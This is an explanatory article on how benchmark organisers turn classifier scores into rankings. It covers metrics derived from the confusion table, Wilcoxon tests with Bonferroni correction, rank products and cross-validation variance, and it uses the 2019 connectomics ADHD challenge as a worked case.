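# Ranking classifiers across many metrics and repeated splits: medians, Wilcoxon tests, multiple-comparison correction and rank products

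## How a benchmark turns scores into a ranking

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task and a body of data on which people run competing systems to compare them. A competition, or challenge, adds organisers, a deadline, test data that the entrants never see, and sometimes a prize. Both usually produce a list of systems ranked from best to worst.

A benchmark ranking condenses many measurements. Organisers may score each system on accuracy, sensitivity and a dozen other measures, and repeat the scoring over many random divisions of the data. They then have to decide how to summarise the scores, when a gap between two systems is more than luck, and how to rank two systems when each scores better on a different measure. The gaps can be small. *How to judge a competition* (Pavão, 2023) cites the Global Wheat Detection contest, in which the top three entrants shared 15,000 dollars and the scores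 for third and fourth place differed by 0.0001.

The 2019 Connectomics in NeuroImaging Transfer Learning Challenge went through all of these steps and published its tables. Entrants had to use brain scans to distinguish children with a psychiatric diagnosis from other children.

### Answers, metrics and splits

A classifier is a function that assigns an example, such as a brain scan, to a class, such as "patient" or "control" (a person without the condition who serves for comparison). Many classifiers first estimate the probability that the person is a patient, then apply a threshold, often 0.5, to get the label. A learning algorithm uses a training set, which is a set of examples whose classes are already known, to produce a classifier called a trained model.

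To find out how good a trained model is, one runs it on a test set, that is, on examples with known classes that played no part in the training. Suppose the test set holds 25 patients and 25 controls, and the classifier labels 18 of the patients and 10 of the controls as patients. The answers then fall into a table with four cells:

| | Labelled "patient" | Labelled "control" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 patients | 18 true positives | 7 false negatives |
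| 25 controls | 10 false positives | 15 true negatives |

A metric is a number that scores a system's predictions. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here (18 + 15)/50 = 0.66. Sensitivity is the share of patients whom the classifier finds, 18/25 = 0.72. Specificity is the share of controls whom it labels correctly, 15/25 = 0.60. Precision, calculated down a column of the table, is the share of people labelled as patients who are patients, 18/28 = 0.64. For some metrics a lower value is better, such as the false negative rate, which is the share of patients whom the classifier misses (7/25 = 0.28).

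The area under the curve, or AUC, is calculated from the numbers that a classifier converts into labels. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher number than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half. If two patients have 0.9 and 0.4 and two controls have 0.6 and 0.2, the patient has the higher number in three of the four patient-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5 and, when the two classes are the same size, an accuracy of about 0.5.

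The metric that deserves most weight depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In medicine, Pavão notes, a false alarm can lead to needless procedures, while a missed disease can fatally delay treatment, so sensitivity matters a good deal. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) found that many researchers nonetheless reported only accuracy. At a leading machine-learning conference, 58 to 80 per cent of the papers comparing classifiers did so each year from 1999 to 2003.

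One run on one test set gives one value per metric, and a different sample of test cases would have given a somewhat different value. Organisers therefore often score a system many times on different portions of their data. A split is one random division of the data into parts for training or scoring. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into K equal parts, or folds, trains on all but one, scores on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. With 50 cases and K = 5, each fold holds 10 cases and the procedure yields five scores. Repeated cross-validation does this M times with new random folds each time, giving K × M scores. The analyst can produce any number of scores this way, but there are still only 50 cases. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, point out that scores from overlapping splits are not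 independent, because the same observation can contribute to many of them.

### From many scores to one list

With several systems, several metrics and several splits, the usual route to a ranking has five steps.

1. Score every system on every metric and every split.
2. For each metric, reduce a system's scores to one summary, such as the median (the middle value once the scores stand in order of size), and rank the systems by it.
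3. For each pair of systems and each metric, test whether the difference is larger than luck would readily produce.
4. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of tests.
5. Merge each system's ranks on all the metrics into a single number, and sort by that number.

A system's rank is its place in the order on one metric. To handle ties, Pavão's formula defines the rank as 1, plus 1 for every system with a better score, plus ½ for every other system with the same score. Accuracies of 0.68, 0.55, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.50 therefore get ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. Ranks make it possible to combine metrics that run on different scales, but they discard the size of the gaps. In this example, the best system leads the next two by 0.13, and those two lead the fourth by only 0.02.

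The testing step uses two ideas from statistics, the null hypothesis and the p-value. A null hypothesis is usually the assumption that there is no difference. Suppose classifiers A and B label the same people, and for ten of those people exactly one classifier is right, A in eight cases and B in two. (Cases where both are right or both are wrong do not help to tell them apart.) If the two were equally good, each of the ten cases would be as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that ten fair tosses would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, which is 112/1024, or about 0.11. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it more generally as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including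 the null hypothesis.

Analysts compare the p-value with the significance level, a cut-off that they should have fixed beforehand and that is most often 0.05. At that level, a result of 9 to 1 is significant, with a p-value of 0.02, but a result of 8 to 2 is not.

A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2 per cent chance of being true. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists this misreading among the more severe and widespread mistakes. Greenland and colleagues add a warning that is important for benchmarks. The calculation takes all its assumptions as given, so a small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that some other assumption is. The example above assumes, for instance, that the ten people count as ten separate tosses. If the analyst scans each person twice, gets the same answers both times, and enters the result as 16 to 4, the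 p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the study still has only ten people.

A benchmark that compares many pairs of systems on many metrics needs many tests. With hundreds of tests, some p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests.

Merging the ranks is a step of its own, with its own room for choice. Pavão describes the problem as a score matrix, with a row for each candidate and a column for each "judge", where a judge may be a metric, a dataset or any other scoring procedure. The chapter's small example has three candidates and four judges. Turned on its side, with the judges as rows, it looks like this:

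| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Judge 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Judge 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Candidate 1 has the highest average score, 0.625, against 0.60 for each of the others. Candidates 1 and 3 share the highest median score, 0.60. All three candidates tie on mean rank, the ordinary average of a candidate's ranks, at exactly 2. The result from the same twelve numbers therefore depends on which rule someone chooses. Another such rule is the rank product, which takes the geometric mean of the ranks instead of the ordinary one.

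### Three questions a ranking may answer

"System A ranks above system B" can mean different things. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine. Those about choosing between competitors reduce to three: which trained model does better on new cases, which learning algorithm does better on new training data, and which learning algorithm does better on new datasets. Each question has its own independent unit, the thing that could be sampled afresh, unrelated to earlier samples. The amount of evidence depends on the number of these units, not the number of scores.

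**Which trained model does better on new cases?** Dietterich's example is a company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company builds one classifier into the instrument and sells it, and the classifier never changes again. How the company arrived at it is irrelevant to the buyer. What counts is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh case from the population where the instrument will be in use. For a trained model g, with X for the data on a case and Y for its true class,

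error(g) = Pr( g(X) ≠ Y ).

The independent unit is the case. With a separate test set of adequate size, the comparison is fairly simple. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, as in the 8-to-2 example.

A "case" has to be defined carefully. Pavão describes a collection of microscope images of cells from a smaller number of patients, meant for a diagnostic tool that has to work on new patients. Images of the same patient resemble each other, so the patient, rather than the image, is the case. Splitting the data by image can put pictures of the same patient in both the training set and the test set, which risks overestimating how well the tool will work on new patients.

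**Which learning algorithm does better on new training data?** Here Dietterich's example is an e-mail program that learns to filter junk mail. Each user flags unwanted messages, and the program periodically updates its filter from that user's examples. The manufacturer cannot ship a finished classifier and has to choose the algorithm that will go on producing them. The quantity of interest is then an average over everything that can vary in training. In a slightly simplified version of the definition that Eve and colleagues give, for an algorithm F and training sets of size n,

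error(F, n) = average of error( F(D, r) ) over training sets D of size n and random states r,

where r covers such things as the random starting weights of a neural network.

This question involves sources of chance variation that do not arise for a finished model. One algorithm may beat another on a particular training set even though the two are equally good on average. Small changes in the training data can also produce a very different classifier, which Dietterich mentions as a serious problem for decision trees. The independent unit is therefore a freshly drawn training set with its own new test cases, and a proper sample would contain many of these. With a very large dataset, one can approximate this by dividing the data into several training sets that share no cases. Most researchers have too little data for that and use cross-validation instead, where the training sets overlap heavily.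 In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases.

Eve and colleagues observe that comparing finished models may be enough for people who want to deploy one, whereas the research literature is mostly about algorithms. The two comparisons can produce different rankings, because a model may come first through lucky training data, and the order could reverse if everyone trained again on a new sample.

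**Which algorithm does better on new datasets?** A researcher who proposes a general-purpose algorithm wants to claim that it will do well on new problems. Dietterich called this question perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. The independent unit for this claim is a whole dataset, so a thousand patients from one hospital count as one dataset, even if their records are split a thousand times.

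The standard procedure has two stages, which the tutorial *Time for a change* (2016) sets out for a comparison of two classifiers on 54 datasets. The analyst first averages the differences in accuracy over all the cross-validation runs within each dataset, then runs a test with the 54 averages as its sample. Demšar likewise insists that "sample size" in such a test means the number of datasets, not the number of splits or cases. The number of datasets can be as low as five and is usually well below 30.

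Repeated splits do no harm in this design because they are used only to estimate the score on each dataset more precisely, not as separate observations in the test. Demšar therefore considers comparing classifiers across datasets statistically simpler than comparing them on a single dataset. The comparison across datasets does assume that the datasets are independent and reasonably typical of the problems to which the researcher wants to generalise.

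### The 2019 connectomics challenge

Functional connectomics is the study of which brain regions show activity that rises and falls together. The data usually come from resting-state functional MRI, which records a signal from each region over several minutes while the person lies still in the scanner. *Neuropsychiatric Disease Classification Using Functional Connectomics* (Schirmer, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that used such recordings to test whether classifiers detect something real about a disorder or merely fit the peculiarities of their training data. The organisers held it alongside MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing.

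All the participants in the scans were children aged 8 to 12. The organisers released recordings and basic personal data for 120 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 120 controls, 100 of each for training and 20 of each for validation, the stage at which entrants check and adjust a model before they submit it. They kept the test data to themselves. There were two tasks:

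- Task I used 25 new children with ADHD and 25 controls.
- Task II used 25 children with autism who also met the criteria for ADHD, and another 25 controls.

The "transfer" in the challenge's name refers to Task II, in which the organisers ran the ADHD models on the autism group without further training. They wanted to see whether what the models had learned about ADHD would carry over to children who had it together with another condition. In most work on transfer learning, researchers train the model further on the second problem.

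Five systems arrived before the deadline:

- S1 is a support vector machine, a common type of classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Its team tried many combinations of brain atlas, connectivity measure and classifier, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.
- S2 is also a support vector machine. Its inputs are the eigenvalues of a matrix that summarises the structure of each child's brain network.
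- S3 is a support vector machine too, with a training procedure that discourages decisions that depend on sex, age or handedness.
- S4, from the same team as S3, takes a majority vote among five classifiers, each with a different kind of input.
- S5 is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, which works on the recorded signals directly and averages the output of ten trained networks.

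Each team submitted a trained model in a software container, and the organisers ran them all on the same machine, one child at a time. Each model returned a label and a probability for each child. Nobody retrained the models at this stage. The challenge therefore falls in the same category as the blood-cell instrument, because it compares five trained models on new cases. The independent unit is the child, and each task had 50 children.

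The organisers scored every system on 16 metrics. Five are shares of right answers: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value. Four are shares of wrong answers: the false negative, false positive, false discovery and false omission rates. Six combine such shares into one figure: the F1-score, the geometric mean, the Matthews correlation coefficient, optimized precision, informedness and markedness. The last is the AUC, the only metric not calculated from the same four counts of right and wrong answers. Schirmer and colleagues give two reasons for using so many metrics: the field does not agree on which is best, and each one assesses a different aspect of a system.

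To get a distribution of scores instead of a single value, they split the 50 test children into five folds of ten, matched so that the folds did not differ detectably in sex, age, IQ or handedness. They computed each metric on four of the five folds, leaving out each fold in turn, and repeated this 100 times with new splits. They call this cross-validation, but unlike in ordinary cross-validation, no training took place, and the scores came from the four folds together instead of the one left out. This produced 500 values per system and metric, each computed from 40 of the same 50 children. For one task, that makes 5 × 16 × 500 = 40,000 scores.

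For each metric, the organisers ordered the systems by the median of the 500 values. They compared each pair of systems with a Wilcoxon test, which uses the signs of the paired differences and the ranks of their sizes. Five systems form ten pairs, so 16 metrics and two tasks required 320 tests. The Bonferroni correction gives a level of 0.05/320, or about 0.00016, and the organisers set the cut-off at 0.0001. They then computed each system's rank product over the 16 metrics and ordered the systems from lowest to highest. They also drew calibration curves, which show whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, but did not use them in the ranking.

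The published medians for four of the metrics are as follows.

| System | Task I: accuracy | Task I: AUC | Task I: sensitivity | Task I: specificity | Task II: accuracy | Task II: AUC | Task II: sensitivity | Task II: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| S2 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| S3 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
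| S4 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| S5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Each value comes from 40 children, so an accuracy of 0.68 means 27 right answers and an accuracy of 0.55 means 22. The row for S1 shows why a single metric can mislead. In Task I, S1 has the best sensitivity of the five systems and the worst specificity, because it labels about three quarters of the children as patients whether or not they have ADHD.

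In Schirmer and colleagues' final ranking for Task I, S5 came first with a rank product of 1.1, followed by S2 (2.4), S4 (2.7), S1 (3.1) and S3 (3.6). In Task II, S5 (1.3) and S2 (1.4) again took the first two places, followed by S1 (2.3), S3 (2.6) and S4 (3.6).

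## Many metrics from one table of right and wrong answers

The 16 metrics in the connectomics challenge provide at most three independent pieces of evidence about a system. The AUC is one, and the other 15 metrics all come from the same four counts, two of which determine the other two once the class sizes are known. Many of the 15 therefore repeat one another, exactly or nearly, and a ranking that weights them equally gives extra weight to whatever they repeat.

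### Two free numbers

The published sensitivities and specificities are all multiples of 0.05, which fits 20 patients and 20 controls among the 40 children behind each value. Forty children could fill the four cells of the table in 12,341 ways. With 20 in each class, only 441 ways remain, because the number of patients found and the number of controls labelled correctly can each take 21 values. Those two numbers determine the other two cells, since a system that finds 14 of the 20 patients must have missed 6.

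Most of the definitions are standard, and *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sets out 22 metrics of this kind. When the classes are of equal size, the challenge's 15 metrics reduce to the formulas below, where s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The third column gives the score of a trivial system that classifies every child as a patient, and the fourth gives the best median of any entrant in Task II.

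| Metric | Formula | Everyone a "patient" | Best entrant, Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | s | 1 | 0.70 |
| False negative rate | 1 − s | 0 | 0.30 |
| Specificity | c | 0 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate | 1 − c | 1 | 0.45 |
| Precision | s / (s + 1 − c) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| False discovery rate | 1 − precision | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Negative predictive value | c / (c + 1 − s) | undefined | 0.53 |
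| False omission rate | 1 − negative predictive value | undefined | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | (s + c) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Informedness | s + c − 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Markedness | precision + negative predictive value − 1 | undefined | 0.05 |
| Matthews correlation | ±√(informedness × markedness) | undefined | 0.05 |
| F1-score | 2s / (s + 2 − c) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | s / √(s + 1 − c) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
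| Optimized precision, as published | 20(s + c) − \|s − c\| / (s + c) | 19 | 20.86 |

The AUC can't be calculated from this table because it depends on the order of the scores used to assign the labels. *LxCIM* (2025), which proposes another rank-based metric, distinguishes such metrics from those that need only the four counts. Moving the threshold changes the labels and therefore the 15 metrics, but not the AUC. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, the same set of scores has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.35 at a threshold of 0.280, and a sensitivity of 0.78 and a precision of 0.70 at a threshold of 0.568. In Task I of the challenge, S4 tied for second place on accuracy but had the lowest AUC of the five systems.

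### Exact and near duplicates

Four pairs of metrics are exact complements. A system either finds or misses each patient, so the false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. Likewise, the false positive rate complements specificity, the false discovery rate complements precision, and the false omission rate complements the negative predictive value. A higher value is better for one metric in each pair and a lower value is better for the other, so both rank the systems in the same order. In *BenchMetrics*, which compares metrics by their mathematical behaviour, Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu left out all such complements as redundant. Doing the same here would cut the challenge's list from 16 metrics to 12.

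The published rankings break this rule once. In Task II, S2 is second and S3 third on the false positive rate, but the order is reversed on specificity, which is impossible for exact complements. Both systems have a median of 0.50 on both metrics, so they should have tied, as they did in Task I.

Informedness is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the classes are the same size, this equals 2 × accuracy − 1. For example, S5 had 27 right answers out of 40 in Task I, an accuracy of 0.675, and its published informedness is 0.35. The formula can fail when class sizes differ. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, the accuracy is 0.89, so the formula gives 0.78, but the informedness is 0.70.

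The Matthews correlation coefficient follows from two other metrics whatever the class sizes. Let TP, TN, FP and FN be the counts of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, and let D = TP × TN − FP × FN. Write P and N for the numbers of patients and controls, and P′ and N′ for the numbers of people labelled as patients and as controls. Then

informedness = D / (P × N),

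markedness = D / (P′ × N′),

Matthews correlation = D / √(P × N × P′ × N′).

The product of the first two metrics is the square of the third. In the earlier example with 18 true positives, 7 false negatives, 10 false positives and 15 true negatives, D is 200, and the three metrics are 0.320, 0.325 and 0.322. When the classes are equal in size, the three metrics are equal exactly when a system labels half of the people as patients. Their published medians for the two test sets differ by more than 0.01 only for S1 in Task II, where S1 labelled about three quarters of the children as patients.

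The name "geometric mean" refers to two different metrics. Baygin and colleagues use it for √(sensitivity × specificity). Schirmer and colleagues define it as √(sensitivity × precision), and their published values fit that definition. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so it nearly equals this second geometric mean unless sensitivity and precision are far apart. The medians of the two metrics differ by at most 0.01 for every system in both tasks, and the rankings are identical.

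S1 ranked second on the geometric mean in Task I and first in Task II under Schirmer and colleagues' definition. With the other definition, √(sensitivity × specificity), S1's values calculated from the medians are 0.43 and 0.37, the lowest in each task.

### What the "optimized precision" column contains

Despite its name, optimized precision is a modified accuracy. It subtracts a penalty for uneven performance on the two classes:

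optimized precision = accuracy − |s − c| / (s + c).

This metric cannot exceed 1, because accuracy is at most 1, but the challenge's published values run from 16.94 to 32.97. These values make sense if accuracy was entered into the formula as the number of right answers out of 40. In Task I, S5 had 27 right answers, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.65, which gives 27 − 0.05/1.35 = 26.96. S1 had 20 right answers, a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.25, which gives 20 − 0.50/1.00 = 19.5. Both results match the published values.

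The validation set allows a cleaner check because the organisers scored it as a single set of 20 patients and 20 controls. The formula reproduces all five values published for that set to two decimals. In the test results, a few values differ slightly from those calculated from the median sensitivity and specificity, because the medians of different metrics can come from different splits.

With accuracy as a count, the penalty hardly matters, because one more right answer adds a full point and the penalty is below 1 unless a system gets an entire class wrong. The column therefore ranks systems by accuracy, and the penalty only breaks ties. On the intended scale, the penalty can exceed the accuracy. S1 in Task II would score 0.45 − 0.56 = −0.11, far below every other system, but in the published ranking it ties with S4 for fourth place. Even in its intended form, optimized precision came near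 the bottom when Canbek and colleagues ranked 15 metrics for robustness.

### Duplicates as hidden weights

In Task I, the 16 metrics produced only seven different rankings. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Ranking in Task I, best first | Metrics that produced it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| S5, S2 = S4, S3, S1 | accuracy, informedness, markedness, Matthews correlation, optimized precision | 5 |
| S5, S1, S2, S4, S3 | F1-score, geometric mean | 2 |
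| S5, S4, S2, S3, S1 | precision, false discovery rate | 2 |
| S5, S2, S4, S3, S1 | negative predictive value, false omission rate | 2 |
| S1, S5, S2, S3 = S4 | sensitivity, false negative rate | 2 |
| S5, S4, S2 = S3, S1 | specificity, false positive rate | 2 |
| S5, S2, S3, S1, S4 | AUC | 1 |

If each metric counts equally, the ranking by accuracy is counted five times and the ranking by AUC once. Schirmer and colleagues give no reason for this weighting, which comes from how many names the literature has for closely related quantities. The rank product has the same weights, and the duplicate metrics also add to the number of significance tests. Task II had nine different rankings, or eight without the inconsistency between specificity and the false positive rate.

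The list also favours the positive class. Six of the 15 metrics ignore the true negatives: sensitivity, precision, their two complements, the F1-score and the geometric mean. Only four ignore the true positives. The list has no versions of the F1-score and the geometric mean that treat the controls as the positive class, although which class counts as positive is a convention. In one table of 1,000 cases from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the two class names raises the F1-score from 0.727 to 0.984 but leaves the Matthews correlation at 0.715.

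Organisers can look for such overlaps before they rank anyone. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, compared the rankings its metrics produced. Its ten classification metrics fell into four clusters, and the benchmark kept four classification axes. A challenge could do the same with its validation results, but correlations from five systems would be a weak guide. Organisers should therefore start with the algebra, which identifies exact duplicates without any data.

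### A system that calls everyone a patient

A program that labels every child a patient, whatever the brain scan shows, has a sensitivity of 1 and a false negative rate of 0. Half of the children are patients, so its precision is 0.50, its F1-score 0.67 and its geometric mean 0.71. In Task II it would have beaten all five entrants on every one of these metrics except precision. In Task I it would have come first only on sensitivity, the false negative rate and the geometric mean, as S5 had a higher F1-score of 0.70.

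S1 shows a milder form of the same effect. In Task I, it ranked second on the F1-score (0.60) and the geometric mean (0.61). Labelling a random three quarters of the children as patients would give about the same scores on average. In Task II, S1 ranked first on all four metrics that the trivial program would win, although its accuracy was only 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

Averaging two metrics does not necessarily help. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that people building a clinical tool will often care most about the false discovery rate and the false negative rate, and they average the two for Task I. S5 has the best average, 0.32, but the trivial program would beat it with (0.50 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Neither rate uses the true negatives, so mislabelling every control is penalised only lightly.

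The trivial program never predicts "control", so its negative predictive value is 0 divided by 0, and its markedness and Matthews correlation are also undefined. Baygin and colleagues found that a common library reports an undefined precision as 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on one setting. If an undefined negative predictive value were reported as 1, the trivial program would rank first on that metric too.

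Accuracy reveals the program's weakness here because the classes are equal in size. When one class is rare, accuracy can also favour a trivial rule. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.990, against 0.949 for a model that finds 80 of the 100 positive cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the model higher, at 0.875 against 0.500. Running both trivial rules through the scoring code before a challenge opens takes very little effort and shows on which metrics they would rank first.

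### A long list or a short one

The best argument for a long list is that no metric is neutral. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, express many common metrics in a single form:

score = (a × TN + d × TP) / (a × TN + b × FP + c × FN + d × TP),

where a, b, c and d are weights for the four outcomes (c here is a weight, not the specificity). Setting all four to 1 gives accuracy. Setting a and b to 0 and the others to 1 gives sensitivity. The F1-score has a = 0, b = c = ½ and d = 1. With class sizes fixed, the rankings that such scores can produce depend on only two quantities, the relative weight of the two kinds of right answer and the relative weight of the two kinds of error. Choosing a metric means choosing those weights, and the choice of accuracy is no exception.

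Organisers often cannot know which weights their readers would want, because how serious a false alarm or a missed patient is depends on the use. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, point out that well-motivated metrics can rank the same classifiers differently. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives a small example in which four metrics from different families put five classifiers in four different orders, though some of the gaps were tiny and there was only one split.

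This is a good reason to report many metrics, but a weaker reason to merge them into one ranking, because merging also requires weights. Jansen and colleagues consider a weighted sum dubious unless its weights are fully justified, and prefer methods that may leave some systems unordered. Piérard and colleagues tested the usual arithmetic, geometric and harmonic averages of two metrics on simulated results. When 1 per cent of cases were positive, ranking by the average was often no better a compromise than ranking by one of the two metrics alone. An unweighted vote over 16 overlapping metrics has the same problem, and its weights are harder to see.

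Current guidance mostly favours a few metrics from different families, chosen for the purpose. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, developed recommendations for image analysis with a consortium of 73 experts. The user first describes the problem: how common each class is, whether one kind of error is worse, whether the system outputs scores. For classifying whole images, the answers then lead to up to four kinds of metric:

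- one for all classes together, such as accuracy, balanced accuracy or an expected cost;
- one for each class separately, such as the F-score;
- one that covers all thresholds, usually the AUC;
- one for calibration.

Under the orthopaedic reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should likewise justify each metric by the task and the clinical consequences of different errors.

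Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, are stricter. They assessed 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that no system can expect a better score than one that reports the correct probabilities. Second, it should either leave out the harms of errors or weigh them correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only the F1-score met neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* (2025), reports the same counts, and both versions list the same four items as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each class.

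The guides disagree about metrics such as the Matthews correlation. Canbek and colleagues rank it first, and Maier-Hein and colleagues include it among their options, while Van Calster and colleagues advise against it. They disagree largely because they are judging different things. Canbek and colleagues take the labels as given, whereas Van Calster and colleagues judge a model that gives probabilities to a doctor, who acts when they exceed some threshold. They show the difference with a model for ovarian tumours that underestimated the risk of cancer. When they corrected its probabilities, most of the summary metrics based on labels, including accuracy, became markedly worse. The challenge's entrants returned both labels and probabilities, so its organisers could have judged either.

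For clinical usefulness, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit. For n patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The threshold expresses how many false alarms a correct detection is worth. At t = 0.1, the tumour model found 414 cancers among 894 women, with 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.44. The method always includes the trivial rules as baselines. Treating all the women as high risk would give 434 detections and 460 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.43, so the model's advantage at that threshold is small. If t = 0.5 in the challenge, so that one false alarm cancels out one correct detection, calling everyone a patient has a net benefit of 0. On the Task II medians, S1 then gets −0.05 and the best entrants about 0.025.

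A short list is a safeguard only if the organisers fix it before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick the metrics that favour a particular system. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the protocol in advance for this reason. If the organisers also publish the four counts for each system, readers with other priorities can still calculate all 15 of the challenge's label-based metrics.

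## Repeated splits and ordering by the median

For each metric, the connectomics challenge produced 500 scores per system, and the organisers ranked the systems by their median score. Many benchmarks publish such scores as box plots, in which a box spans the middle half of the values and a line marks the median. How much evidence the 500 scores add to a single evaluation depends on what changed from one split to the next.

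### Retraining and rescoring

In a retraining design, the analyst trains a new model on one part of each split and scores it on the rest, so twenty splits give twenty models. Their scores vary because the training data and test cases differ, and often also because the algorithm starts from random weights.

In a rescoring design, the analyst takes one finished model's fixed answers and computes the metric repeatedly on different subsets of a single test set. Schirmer and colleagues did this with their 50 test children. *Does cross-validation work in telling rankings apart?* (Sziklai, Baranyi and Héberger, 2024) examines a similar procedure for fixed rankings, where the analyst leaves out a random share of the ranked objects each time.

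The two designs can produce box plots that look the same. A very low value in a retraining plot may mean that the algorithm sometimes produces a bad model, whereas in a rescoring plot it means only that the model had got many of the omitted cases right.

### The variance of an average over splits

Suppose an analyst retrains an algorithm on K splits of a dataset and averages the K scores. Let s² be the variance of the score on one split, and c the covariance between the scores on two different splits, which measures how far they rise and fall together. (These letters no longer stand for sensitivity and specificity.) The variance of the sum of the scores contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

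Var = s²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × c.

Nadeau and Bengio derived this formula in 2003, and Eve and colleagues build on it. The formula describes how much the average would vary if the analyst repeated the whole procedure on a new dataset of the same size each time.

As K grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches c, so adding splits cannot bring the total below c. Normally c is above zero because all the splits reuse one dataset. Their training sets share most of their cases, their test sets share some, and a case tested in one split may be used for training in another. If the dataset happens to contain unusually easy cases, all the scores rise together, and reshuffling the same cases cannot correct for that.

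Nadeau and Bengio suggested a rough value for the floor, c ≈ t × s², where t is the share of the data in each test set. With t = 0.2, the variance of the average is 0.36 s² after five splits, 0.24 s² after 20 and 0.204 s² after 200. Going from one split to five removes nearly two thirds of the variance. Going from 20 to 200 takes ten times as much computing and removes only 15 per cent of the remaining variance.

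How the splits are drawn also matters. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) divide the variance into one part due to sampling the data and another due to random splitting. They prove that all ordinary designs with the same training share have the same sampling part. K-fold cross-validation keeps the splitting part small because it tests every case exactly once and uses every case equally often for training. Independent random splits lack this balance. With five such splits and a test share of 20 per cent, about a third of the cases never appear in a test set (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

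The AUC is an exception, because it compares pairs of cases. In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, a patient and a control can be compared only if they fall in the same fold. With 25 patients and 25 controls in five balanced folds, one run uses 125 of the 625 possible pairs. Repeating the run with new folds adds more pairs.

The average over retrained models describes the algorithm and can be a poor estimate of any particular model's performance. *Cross-validation* (2021) gives a case where the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the model fitted to the same dataset was below 1 per cent.

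### Why a single run does not reveal its own variance

It is tempting to read the uncertainty of the average off the spread of the K scores. But that spread leaves out whatever moves all the scores together. On average, the sample variance of the scores within one run equals s² − c, and the same difference can arise from very different values of s² and c:

| | s² | c | Average spread within a run | True variance of the average, 20 splits |
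|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Case 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6.2 |

The textbook formula divides the spread by K, which gives 4/20 = 0.2 in both cases. This estimate is too low by exactly c, regardless of the number of splits.

A cleverer formula cannot fix this in general. Let μ be the true mean score. The average of the squared scores has the expected value s² + μ², and the average of the products of two different scores has the expected value c + μ². An estimate that takes a times the squares plus b times the products therefore has the expected value

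a × s² + b × c + (a + b) × μ².

To match the variance formula for all values of s² and c, a must be 1/K and b must be (K − 1)/K. These add up to 1, but μ² cancels only if a and b add up to 0, so no choice of a and b meets both conditions.

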